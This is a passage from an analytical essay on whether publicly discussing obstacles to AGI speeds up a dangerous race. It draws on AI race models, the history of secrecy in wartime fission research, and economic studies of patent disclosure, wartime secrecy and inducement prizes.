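| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger, and called this an information hazard. In their model, total ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge. But they also noticed that teams that already know their own capability sometimes take fewer risks once they learn their rivals', as the last row illustrates. This can happen when µ is small, because both teams are then often weak, and weak teams take more risks when they don't know each other's capability.

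### How decisive the race is

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the structure, with two states as the competitors, but makes the winner partly a matter of chance. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *j* is its rival's, the state wins with probability e^(*mk*) / (e^(*mk*) + e^(*mj*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. If *k* exceeds *j* by 0.3, the state wins 57% of the time at *m* = 1, 86% at *m* = 6 and almost always at *m* = 20.

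Decisiveness (*m*) determines how much a state gains by reducing safety. Suppose two states have equal capability and an enmity of 0.9, and both start out fully safe. Each has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one gives up 0.1 of its safety when *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises only to 52% and its payoff falls to 0.52. When *m* = 6, the same reduction raises its chance to 65% and its payoff to 0.62. Two states that know they are equally capable will therefore stay fully safe when *m* = 1 but start reducing safety to compete with each other when *m* = 6.

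In the main numerical example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, letting the states know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, makes disaster more likely if *m* is above about 6 and less likely if it is below. In a plain summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". Their comparison is with states that know only their own capabilities. States that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are still at least as safe as those.

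A state that has to guess may wrongly think it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of accurate information speeding up a close race. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite four months later. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

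They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, because a state that loses the race may still run dangerous tests during it. If both states contribute equally to overall safety, each state's precautions only partly protect its own victory, so it takes fewer. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, each state's safety effort falls by up to 45% under the formula. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which takes more risks. Dropping the assumption raises the danger whatever the states know about each other.

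### Open science and a tighter race

Ideas never pass from one competitor to another in either model. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considered what happens when developers publish their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as they go. In the short run, openness lets more people use existing work, though he thought this effect was small because so much was already public. In the longer run, it spares laboratories from duplicating each other's work, but it may discourage investment if companies can't profit from ideas they have to share. He thought a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed up or slow down research, but that one developer's decision to publish more would probably speed it up, especially if the work was theoretical.

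Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on speed and worried more that it would make the end of the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them reach the frontier together. Suppose an AI system needs six months of safety work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place to do it. A close race also rules out safety measures that make a system much slower.

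A simple model in one of Bostrom's notes shows why sharing ideas helps small groups catch up. It assumes that AI requires three key ideas and that each researcher finds each idea at a rate of 0.1 per period. In one period, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea and less than a 0.1% chance of finding all three. Ten researchers working together have a 63% chance of finding any given idea and a 25% chance of finding all three, so they are about 290 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only about seven times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

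A list of obstacles might make the ideas easier to find, even though it contains none of them. If it raised the rate at which everyone finds ideas by a fifth, the lone researcher's chance of finding all three would grow by about 68% and the group's by about 35%. The group would still be more than 230 times as likely to find all three. On these numbers, naming obstacles narrows the group's lead far less than publishing the ideas would.

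Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Outside researchers can work on a system's safety, and they may judge the risks better than the people building it. Governments can prepare if they know what AI can do and what developers plan, and they don't need to see any code for this. Much of the information in a list of obstacles is of this kind. He added that openness does less harm while advanced AI is far away, since anything published early would have spread by the final stage anyway, an argument that weakens as AGI gets closer.

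### From rivals' positions to obstacles

Neither race model includes a date for AGI's arrival. If a list of obstacles made every team more capable by the same amount, the gaps between teams would stay the same and so would the risk, even if AGI arrived years sooner. The models therefore can't show whether naming obstacles speeds up AGI.

These models can show what happens when a list of obstacles helps some teams more than others. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, if the leader already knows everything on the list and the weaker team rises to 1.3, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster grows from 70% to 80%. A list that only the leader could use would make the race safer.

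A list of obstacles also shows how far everyone has to go. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which routes led to it. A credible list gives them some information about both. In the first row of the table, learning one's own capability alone raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%.

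Publicly discussing obstacles may also change the decisiveness of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are exploring a wide range of ideas, and high when they can see what effort will achieve. A short, convincing list of obstacles could turn an open-ended search into a set of known tasks, while a long list might persuade developers that AGI is far off and that cutting corners now would gain them little. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk needlessly, and pointing out real obstacles is one way to counter it.

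In a newer model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three laboratories choose how fast to advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. With illustrative figures, several borrowed from the AI Futures Project, the laboratories take 18 months if they race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common speed limit chosen to suit all three, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

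Gan calculates that if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, they would slow to the same 69 months without any rule. No laboratory could get ahead by working faster, and each would fully share the danger its research added to. The apparent conflict with Bostrom's worry arises because his developers can still win by a small margin, which is impossible in Gan's model. Gan points out that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals. Publishing a list of obstacles falls much further short of full, immediate publication, because laboratories would keep their solutions to themselves and still profit from finishing first.

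Some disclosures speed up a race by revealing progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability without technical instructions. A rival may infer that the laboratory has advanced and hurry to catch up, but if the lead were too large to close, the news would discourage the rival instead. As an example of developers responding to such signals, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

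Who names an obstacle may therefore affect what rivals infer about a laboratory's progress, as well as the claim's credibility. An outsider who points out that AI doesn't learn from experience reveals nothing about any laboratory's progress. But if an employee of a leading laboratory calls continual learning the last obstacle, rivals may conclude that the laboratory has overcome the others.

### How closely the race of 2026 fits

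In these models, releasing information is most dangerous when the race is decisive, the competitors are close and hostile, and the information helps those behind more than the leader. Some of these conditions are hard to check. Laboratories publish test results for the models they release, but rivals learn about internal models only later, a delay that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes in its model. Developers today know more about each other than secret weapons programmes did, but less than the full-knowledge case assumes.

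Nobody has measured how decisive the race is. Leading AI systems mostly extend methods that already work, which suggests high decisiveness by the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues. But customers can switch to a later and better model, so arriving first may not settle who leads. Gan chose a value that makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed. At that value, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Halving this sensitivity to head starts lengthens the race from 18 months to 29 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling it shortens the race to under 15 months and raises the chance to 81%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the extreme case, in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds conditions under which developers deploy early even though they expect a net loss from doing so.

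Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. That fits 2026 badly, since several companies train and run powerful models. Every company's precautions matter, which makes the race more dangerous than the one they modeled.

People may also respond to information differently from the competitors in the models. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, a state that knows it is far behind often gives up racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. Each round, a player moved one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe development gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and so did players whose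 opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weak because it came from exploratory analysis after the study's preregistered hypotheses had failed, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included.

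## Secrecy and publication in nuclear fission research, 1939 to 1945

In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing their findings about uranium, a request much like Conjecture's. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany had found that a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, could split a uranium nucleus in two, a process physicists called fission. If each fission released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might release enough energy to power or destroy a city.

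Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. By 1935 he was proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. After the discovery of fission, Szilard raised secrecy again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), quotes Szilard's later explanation that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

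### The campaign to delay publication

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was also studying whether fission releases neutrons. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he would cable if the Americans agreed to withhold their results. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later, saying that every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have *Physical Review* delay the Columbia papers.

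Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a Washington laboratory promised to withhold its results. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The editor of *Physical Review* also joined. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office, so he could put newcomers in touch with the group.

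Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the group might struggle to fund its work on nuclear power. A news agency had also wrongly reported that an American laboratory had already announced the French discovery. That laboratory had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

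### What the April paper added

On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French group's next paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

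These scientists already knew that uranium could split and that splitting it released neutrons. American newspapers had speculated about explosive chain reactions since February. The paper added an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which matters because many neutrons escape or get absorbed without splitting anything. A chain reaction can lose up to half its neutrons if each fission releases two, and about 70% if each releases three and a half. The Columbia estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible, and the French estimate of three and a half made it look likely. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French estimate made the problem look easier than it was.

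The paper removed a doubt about whether the enterprise could work, which made it an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, even though it neither named an obstacle nor explained how to build anything. A list of obstacles to AGI usually has the opposite effect, since it gives reasons to think that current methods will not work. The nearest equivalent to the paper in AI would be convincing evidence that a neglected approach succeeds.

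It is uncertain how long the French could have delayed others by not publishing. Only they and the Columbia group were then doing such experiments, which needed a strong source of radioactivity and considerable skill. But in 1940 Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov in Leningrad published their own work on the number of neutrons released in fission, so secrecy by the French and Columbia groups might have delayed others by only several months, or perhaps a year. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's campaign disastrous, but that is hard to defend given that Germany started early and never built a working reactor, and that the paper that alerted Germany also alerted Britain.

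### The secret about graphite

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. By early 1940, the main candidates were heavy water and graphite, a form of carbon. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, was extremely scarce. Graphite was plentiful, but nobody knew how many neutrons carbon absorbed.

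In April 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson used four tons of graphite to measure the chance that a carbon nucleus absorbs a neutron. Physicists express this chance as an area, and Fermi and Anderson found 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make a graphite reactor plausible. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

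In Heidelberg the following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen put a neutron source inside a graphite sphere 110 centimetres wide and measured how the neutrons spread. They used the formula

absorption = 1 / (3 × *N*² × *s* × *L*²),

where *N* is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, *s* is how readily carbon scatters neutrons, and *L* is the diffusion length, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them. They expected an *L* of 61 centimetres and found 36. That implied an absorption of 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To see how much of this came from impurities, they burned a sample and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. They blamed the remaining 7.5 on carbon itself and concluded that even very pure carbon would hardly work. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that at 7.8 a carbon reactor would produce no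 multiplication of neutrons at all.

Germany's failure to build a working reactor is usually attributed to this mistake. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, blamed Bothe after the war, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History still presents Bothe's result as the reason Germany turned to heavy water. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

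Most of the missing absorption came from boron. A boron nucleus is more than 200,000 times as likely as a carbon nucleus to absorb a slow neutron, so even a few boron atoms per million greatly increase absorption. Some of the boron escaped as a gas when Bothe burned his sample, so he did not find it in the ash. Fermi ran into the same puzzle that month, when the ash of an American graphite absorbed less than half of what a manufacturer's boron measurement predicted. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but the manufacturer's physicist replied that such a loss would be small, much as Bothe had reasoned.

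### Whether the secret mattered

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the wartime measurements and translated the German reports. They found that both sides had used too low a value for scattering, which made their absorption figures about 20% too high. The corrected figures, in millibarns, show how far apart the materials were:

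| Graphite | Wartime figure | Corrected figure | Share due to impurities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary American (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Speer, made from purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| AGOT, used in the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

Pure carbon has a neutron absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was close only because errors in his method cancelled the effect of impure graphite. A repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe's figure was wrong for pure carbon but nearly right for the graphite he could get. Even after correction, the figure for that graphite is almost exactly at Höcker's limit.

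The Germans had also identified the obstacle before Fermi made his measurement. In March 1940 Joos told the Army that boron was the most dangerous impurity in carbon and that strong heating did not remove it. Bothe knew of this work, but a colleague had found no boron in a sample of high-grade graphite, so he thought his own was free of it. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in Bothe's graphite and suggested how it might have vanished from the ash. By February 1942 the Army accepted that boron had distorted the measurement, but it judged purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce.

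Publishing Fermi's figure would have given the Germans a reason to distrust Bothe's result three months before Hanle gave them one. They would still have needed cleaner graphite, and the figure would not have helped them make it. Germany's best graphite had depended on American petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and those imports had stopped in January 1940. Coke of any kind was scarce because steelmakers needed it. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant graphite purified by extra heat, which removes other minerals but not boron.

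The historian Mark Walker had earlier challenged writers who accepted Heisenberg's version uncritically. Park and colleagues argue that shortages and wartime priorities explain the German decision better than Bothe's error does. After the defeats of December 1941, the Army would support uranium research only if it was certain to yield something useful in the foreseeable future. It concluded that the work would not produce results soon enough to decide the war and passed it to a civilian ministry. The physicists concentrated on heavy water, which needed much less uranium, but they never obtained enough of it. This account fits the documents better than one that blames a single fatal mistake. The secret may still have caused some delay, since a confident Army might have looked harder for clean carbon in 1940, but any delay was probably small.

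The American side shows even more clearly that naming an obstacle can achieve little by itself. In early 1941 Szilard pressed graphite manufacturers about boron, and the largest, National Carbon, replied that the necessary research was too big to be desirable. The solution came from Speer, a small Pennsylvania company that wanted electrodes to conduct better and had noticed that coke from a nearby refinery was unusually pure. Two physicists visited Speer in the winter of 1941–42 and had it leave out materials that added impurities, although this halved the yield. In May 1942 a test pile of Speer's graphite and uranium reached a multiplication factor of 0.995, just short of the 1 that a chain reaction needs.

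The government then gave the graphite its highest production priority and took over National Carbon's capacity. The company raised its furnaces from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C and had workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. Fermi's reactor ran on 2 December 1942. Szilard had told the people best placed to remove the obstacle about it nearly two years earlier, but they started work only when they had an order and the money to fill it.

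Secrecy also had drawbacks. The British followed the French in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice, so Fermi's silence may have misled them as well as the Germans. The German Army passed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never received Hanle's results directly. If he had combined them with the better scattering value he used in 1944, he would have calculated 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost the same as the American figure.

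### When the papers stopped

In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. This was the easiest route to a bomb. Turner didn't realize that he had solved much of the problem of obtaining material for one, but he agreed to delay publication. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the first step on the same route. They had not connected their work with fission, so they saw no reason to withhold it.

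The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a voluntary censorship committee. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and its members decided by post which ones to hold back. Within weeks it controlled the publication of fission research across the United States, with no government involvement. Szilard's arguments for secrecy had changed little since 1939, but German troops were now overrunning France.

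Flerov was by then a young lieutenant servicing Soviet military aircraft, but he still looked for papers on uranium in his spare time. He noticed that they had suddenly disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that other countries were secretly building a bomb. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he wrote a series of letters in 1941 and 1942 to scientists and officials, including Stalin. Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of science for the State Defense Committee, later recalled the letters as one of the essential factors in the decision to start a weapons programme.

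The evidence supports a smaller role for the letter to Stalin than popular accounts often give it. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had been reporting on foreign bomb projects since the autumn of 1941, and a briefing for Stalin a year later was based on their reports. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, credit both the scientists' appeals and the intelligence for the order of 28 September 1942 that restarted uranium research. Open publication had already prompted a similar appeal in February 1941, when the physicist Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged military work on atomic energy, citing recent research published by others, mostly abroad.

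Flerov's inference was still good. Suppose he had thought it 20% likely that the Americans had a bomb project, and that papers would vanish with 90% probability if they did and 10% if they didn't. The papers' disappearance should then have raised his estimate to 69%. Silence is informative in this way only when an observer expects publications and has few other explanations for their absence. Flerov could infer from it that others took a bomb seriously, but not how they were making one. The spies supplied technical details, which Kovalchuk and colleagues think saved the Soviet programme about a year.

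A forum reader who never mentions an obstacle sends no such signal, because nobody expected a post. A leading AI laboratory that stops publishing on one subject might send one, especially if its researchers had written about it regularly. Rivals are less likely to notice the silence if the laboratory already keeps most of its methods secret.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Szilard's plan needed the agreement of a handful of laboratories and journals, and one refusal was enough to defeat it. Far more people work on AI, and they can post their findings online without asking an editor. Measuring carbon's neutron absorption also took a specialist laboratory and tons of graphite, whereas ordinary users can see many of AI's obstacles. Fermi's figure is more like the result of an expensive experiment inside an AI company, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

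Breit's censorship worked because American physicists had a common enemy and felt practically at war. When the state took over, it could also order factories to solve the graphite problem. But AI companies compete with each other, and many of the people who would have to stay silent disagree about whether AGI is dangerous. A government could impose secrecy on AI research, but the fission case suggests that it might also supply the money and materials to overcome a known obstacle.

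Commercial incentives are different now. Joliot-Curie wanted to publish partly because being first would help him raise money, whereas AI companies can profit from keeping a fix secret and do so without anyone appealing to their conscience. Customer complaints about what the models can't do also give these companies a reason to work on obstacles, an incentive National Carbon lacked in 1941. For both reasons, an outsider's list of obstacles adds less now than it would have then.

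The two cases are more alike in their dependence on physical resources. The German Army knew about boron but could not get clean coke, just as an AI developer may know about an obstacle but lack the computing power to test ways around it. But computing power is easier to get than clean coke was in wartime, because developers can buy or rent more.

Secrets also spread when people move. The war kept German physicists out of Chicago, so they did not learn what Fermi's group had found out about graphite. AI researchers can leave one company for another, and although contracts may forbid them to take documents, they still remember which approaches failed and which problem their old team thought most important. Secrecy about an obstacle is therefore likely to end sooner in AI than it did between wartime enemies, and even during the war the Soviet Union found people inside the American project who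 were willing to pass on what they knew.

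## Measured effects of secrecy, disclosure and prizes

The fission story is a single case, and historians can only guess what would have happened if the physicists had chosen differently. Economists have looked for larger samples by studying occasions when a law, a war or a new library changed what thousands of inventors or scientists could read, while similar people kept the same access. The difference between the two groups is an estimate of how much the information mattered. Nobody can observe the growth of knowledge directly, so most of these studies count patents, papers and citations.

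### Withholding finished inventions

The United States kept much more than fission research secret during the Second World War. Under a law of July 1940, the Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber, and anyone who broke one risked two years in prison. It lifted nearly all of them on a single day in November 1945, so an inventor's silence could have lasted anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when they had applied.

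In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later invention. He identified about 8,500 of the secret applications, leaving out those from the atomic bomb project because most of them stayed secret after 1945. He compared the ones that became patents with other patents from the same year and technical class, then checked whether inventions kept secret for longer fared worse in that comparison.

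Across the whole sample, long secrecy had no detectable effect on whether any later patent cited the invention. But it did make a citation less likely for firms outside the government's wartime research programme. Relative to comparable patents, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than their secret patents from 1940. The gap came from patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the secret one, and it faded among later patents. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work on these technologies by a few years rather than preventing it permanently.

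Patents only began to list citations in 1947, so Gross could not use citations to find follow-on work in patents printed before then. He partly addressed this by tracing new technical words from patent titles, which showed a similar pattern. It is harder to separate the effect of missing information from the other effects of a secrecy order, which also delayed the inventor's patent rights and could keep products off the market. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the catalogues that the chemical company Du Pont issued in 1944 and 1946, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents. Some of the shortfall in follow-on work may therefore be due to a lack of profits and products.

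During the First World War, scientists in Germany and its allies lost contact with scientists in Britain, France and, later, the United States. Journals arrived late or not at all, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war the victors boycotted German science. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared those whose fields had relied on the best research from enemy countries with those whose fields had relied on the best research from home.

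Germany led the world in biochemistry, and before World War I, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research went to work from what became the enemy side, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative to the biologists. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%.

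Fields that depended on Germany might have suffered during the war for reasons other than lost access to papers. Iaria and colleagues checked several of these, and the result held when they allowed for war deaths, left out chemists (who did the most weapons work), and compared only scientists in the same discipline and on the same side. The two sides' research began to converge again in the 1920s, but the scientists who had depended on enemy research had not caught up by 1930, which is harder for their explanation to account for. Losing contact may have done lasting harm, or something besides access to papers may have changed.

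### Making solutions easier to find

Before the Internet, American inventors could search the full collection of patents only at the Patent Office near Washington or at a library that held copies. There were 20 such libraries in 1975. The Patent Office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with those around 267 libraries, usually in the same state, that held government documents but no patent collection.

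Inventors within 15 miles of a new patent library filed about 3.2 more patents per 100,000 people each year, an increase of 18%. Other methods of calculation gave increases of between 8% and 20%. The increase came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if inventors were picking up ideas from the collection. It was largest in chemistry, where patents tend to give specific, usable information.

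Libraries had to apply to join the scheme, so the same pattern could have appeared if ambitious librarians in towns that were about to boom were the ones who applied. Furman and colleagues think this unlikely. Patenting in the two groups of areas had followed similar paths before the libraries opened, and local industry does not easily explain the order in which they opened. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco did. Some librarians said the annual training trip to Washington was part of what attracted them to the scheme.

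In 1999 Congress passed a law that made new patent applications public sooner. Until then, the Patent Office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Under the new law, it published most applications filed from 29 November 2000 onwards after 18 months. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American patents whose owners had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. Europe had always published after 18 months, so they used the European applications to estimate how interest in each invention would have changed without the new law.

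American patents received 14.7% more citations than their twins over the ten years after publication, and took 25% to 29% less time to collect their first few. The second result overstates how much progress sped up, because Hegde and colleagues measured the delay from the date of application, and inventors can hardly learn from an unpublished application. Part of the shorter delay is just the earlier publication. The delay also fell, by about a fifth as much, for patents that the office granted within 18 months, which the law should not have affected.

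Before the law, American patents took a simple average of 30 to 33 months to receive their first citation, and afterwards they took 27 to 29 months. That drop is much smaller than the change in publication date, which the law brought forward by about two years according to the working paper, or about a year and a half according to the version that Hegde and colleagues published in 2023. Many follow-on inventors were evidently not relying on the Patent Office to learn what others had done.

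Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. Hegde and colleagues measured the overlap between each patent's technical categories and those of patents that other firms filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. By then, inventors could have read an application published at 18 months. Overlap fell by about 2% among the most similar pairs and rose by about 12% among moderately related ones. This would be expected if some inventors moved slightly away from what a rival had already done, while others borrowed from work they would not otherwise have seen. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, inventors abandoned up to 5% fewer applications after the law. Firms whose patents the law brought forward the most also raised their research spending, by 4% for each additional 16 months or so of earlier publication.

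Only one of these studies assigned disclosure at random. For *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) commissioned articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia did not cover. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on chemistry, and in January 2015 the researchers posted a random half of them on Wikipedia and held back the rest, according to a news report in *Nature* (Zastrow, 2017). They then compared the wording of later scientific papers with both sets and found that it had moved closer to the posted articles. The average posted article drew 4,400 views a month, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Thompson worked.

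Random assignment rules out the possibility that the posted topics were about to become popular anyway. But 43 articles is a small sample, and the trial measured the words that chemists used, which can change without any discovery coming sooner. Thompson and Hanley also studied a much larger set of existing articles without an experiment. In a passage quoted by the blog post *Wikipedia could be good for research* (2021), they estimated that the association between a Wikipedia article and later papers was about half as strong as that for a review article, which is a specialist's survey of a field. The comparison is useful because an essay about the obstacles to AGI often resembles a review article more than a patent, in that it collects what specialists already know and makes it easier to read.

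### Announcing a problem

None of this work isolates the effect of saying that a problem exists, because all of it involves information about existing solutions or findings. An American patent has to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so the patent libraries, the 1999 law and the wartime secrecy orders all changed access to solutions. The scientists cut off in 1914 lost finished results and methods, as well as news of which questions their foreign colleagues thought important. The Wikipedia articles explained established chemistry. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas have studied the publicity that prizes bring to winning technologies, which have already been built.

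Prizes for inventions that do not yet exist are a closer parallel to publicly discussing obstacles, because the organiser has to say what it wants. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual competitions for new farm technology between 1839 and 1939, with trials, medals and cash awards. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement prizes and innovation*, matched these awards with patent records. The prizes attracted many more entries, and patents of the time were of higher quality in the prize categories.

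Organisers usually offer prizes in areas where people already expect progress, so the prize may not have caused any burst of invention that follows. For part of the period, however, the Society chose its categories by strict rotation, whether or not the technology was fashionable, and the effect on patents was especially clear under this scheme. This makes the study better evidence about announcements than the many anecdotes about famous prizes.

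Medals worked particularly well, and the 2011 version of *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* reports that they mattered more than money. Inventors apparently responded to more than the cash, which makes it a little more plausible that public attention to a problem could draw effort without payment. But a medal from the Society could presumably help a manufacturer sell machines, while an essay that names an obstacle offers no such commercial benefit. The competitions also gave inventors a deadline, a test and a crowd of potential customers, and AI benchmarks with prize money have some of the same features. The effect of a prize therefore combines naming a problem with several other inducements, and the study's results cannot show how much the naming contributed.

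The competitions also provide evidence on whether naming a problem creates new work or only redirects existing work. According to the 2011 version, redirection of existing inventive activity could not explain the improvement. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that redirection explains only part of it. For AGI, redirected effort may save no time, as in the earlier example of the laboratory with three teams, while new people and money can. Going by the published abstract, the Society's prizes probably redirected some existing effort and attracted some new people and money.

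Naming obstacles may even increase duplicated work, the opposite of the effect of disclosing solutions. Rivals who read a patent learn that somebody has solved a problem, so they can build on the solution or try something else. A list of open problems shows them what is still available. Five laboratories that read the same persuasive essay on continual learning might all start on it, each hiding its results from the others. The extra attempts could still bring a solution sooner, since the fastest of five teams will usually beat a single team, but much of the effort would be wasted. The drop in overlap that Hegde and colleagues found among very similar patents is therefore not evidence that lists of obstacles would reduce duplication.

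None of these studies directly examines a published list of open problems. A study that did would need to compare progress on the listed problems with progress on equally important and difficult problems that the list left out. That is hard to arrange because experts pick problems that look important or ripe for solution, and other researchers would probably have worked on many of them anyway. Leaving some problems off the list at random, as Thompson and Hanley did with their articles, or by an arbitrary rule like the Society's rotation, would solve this.

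### Large, well-informed laboratories

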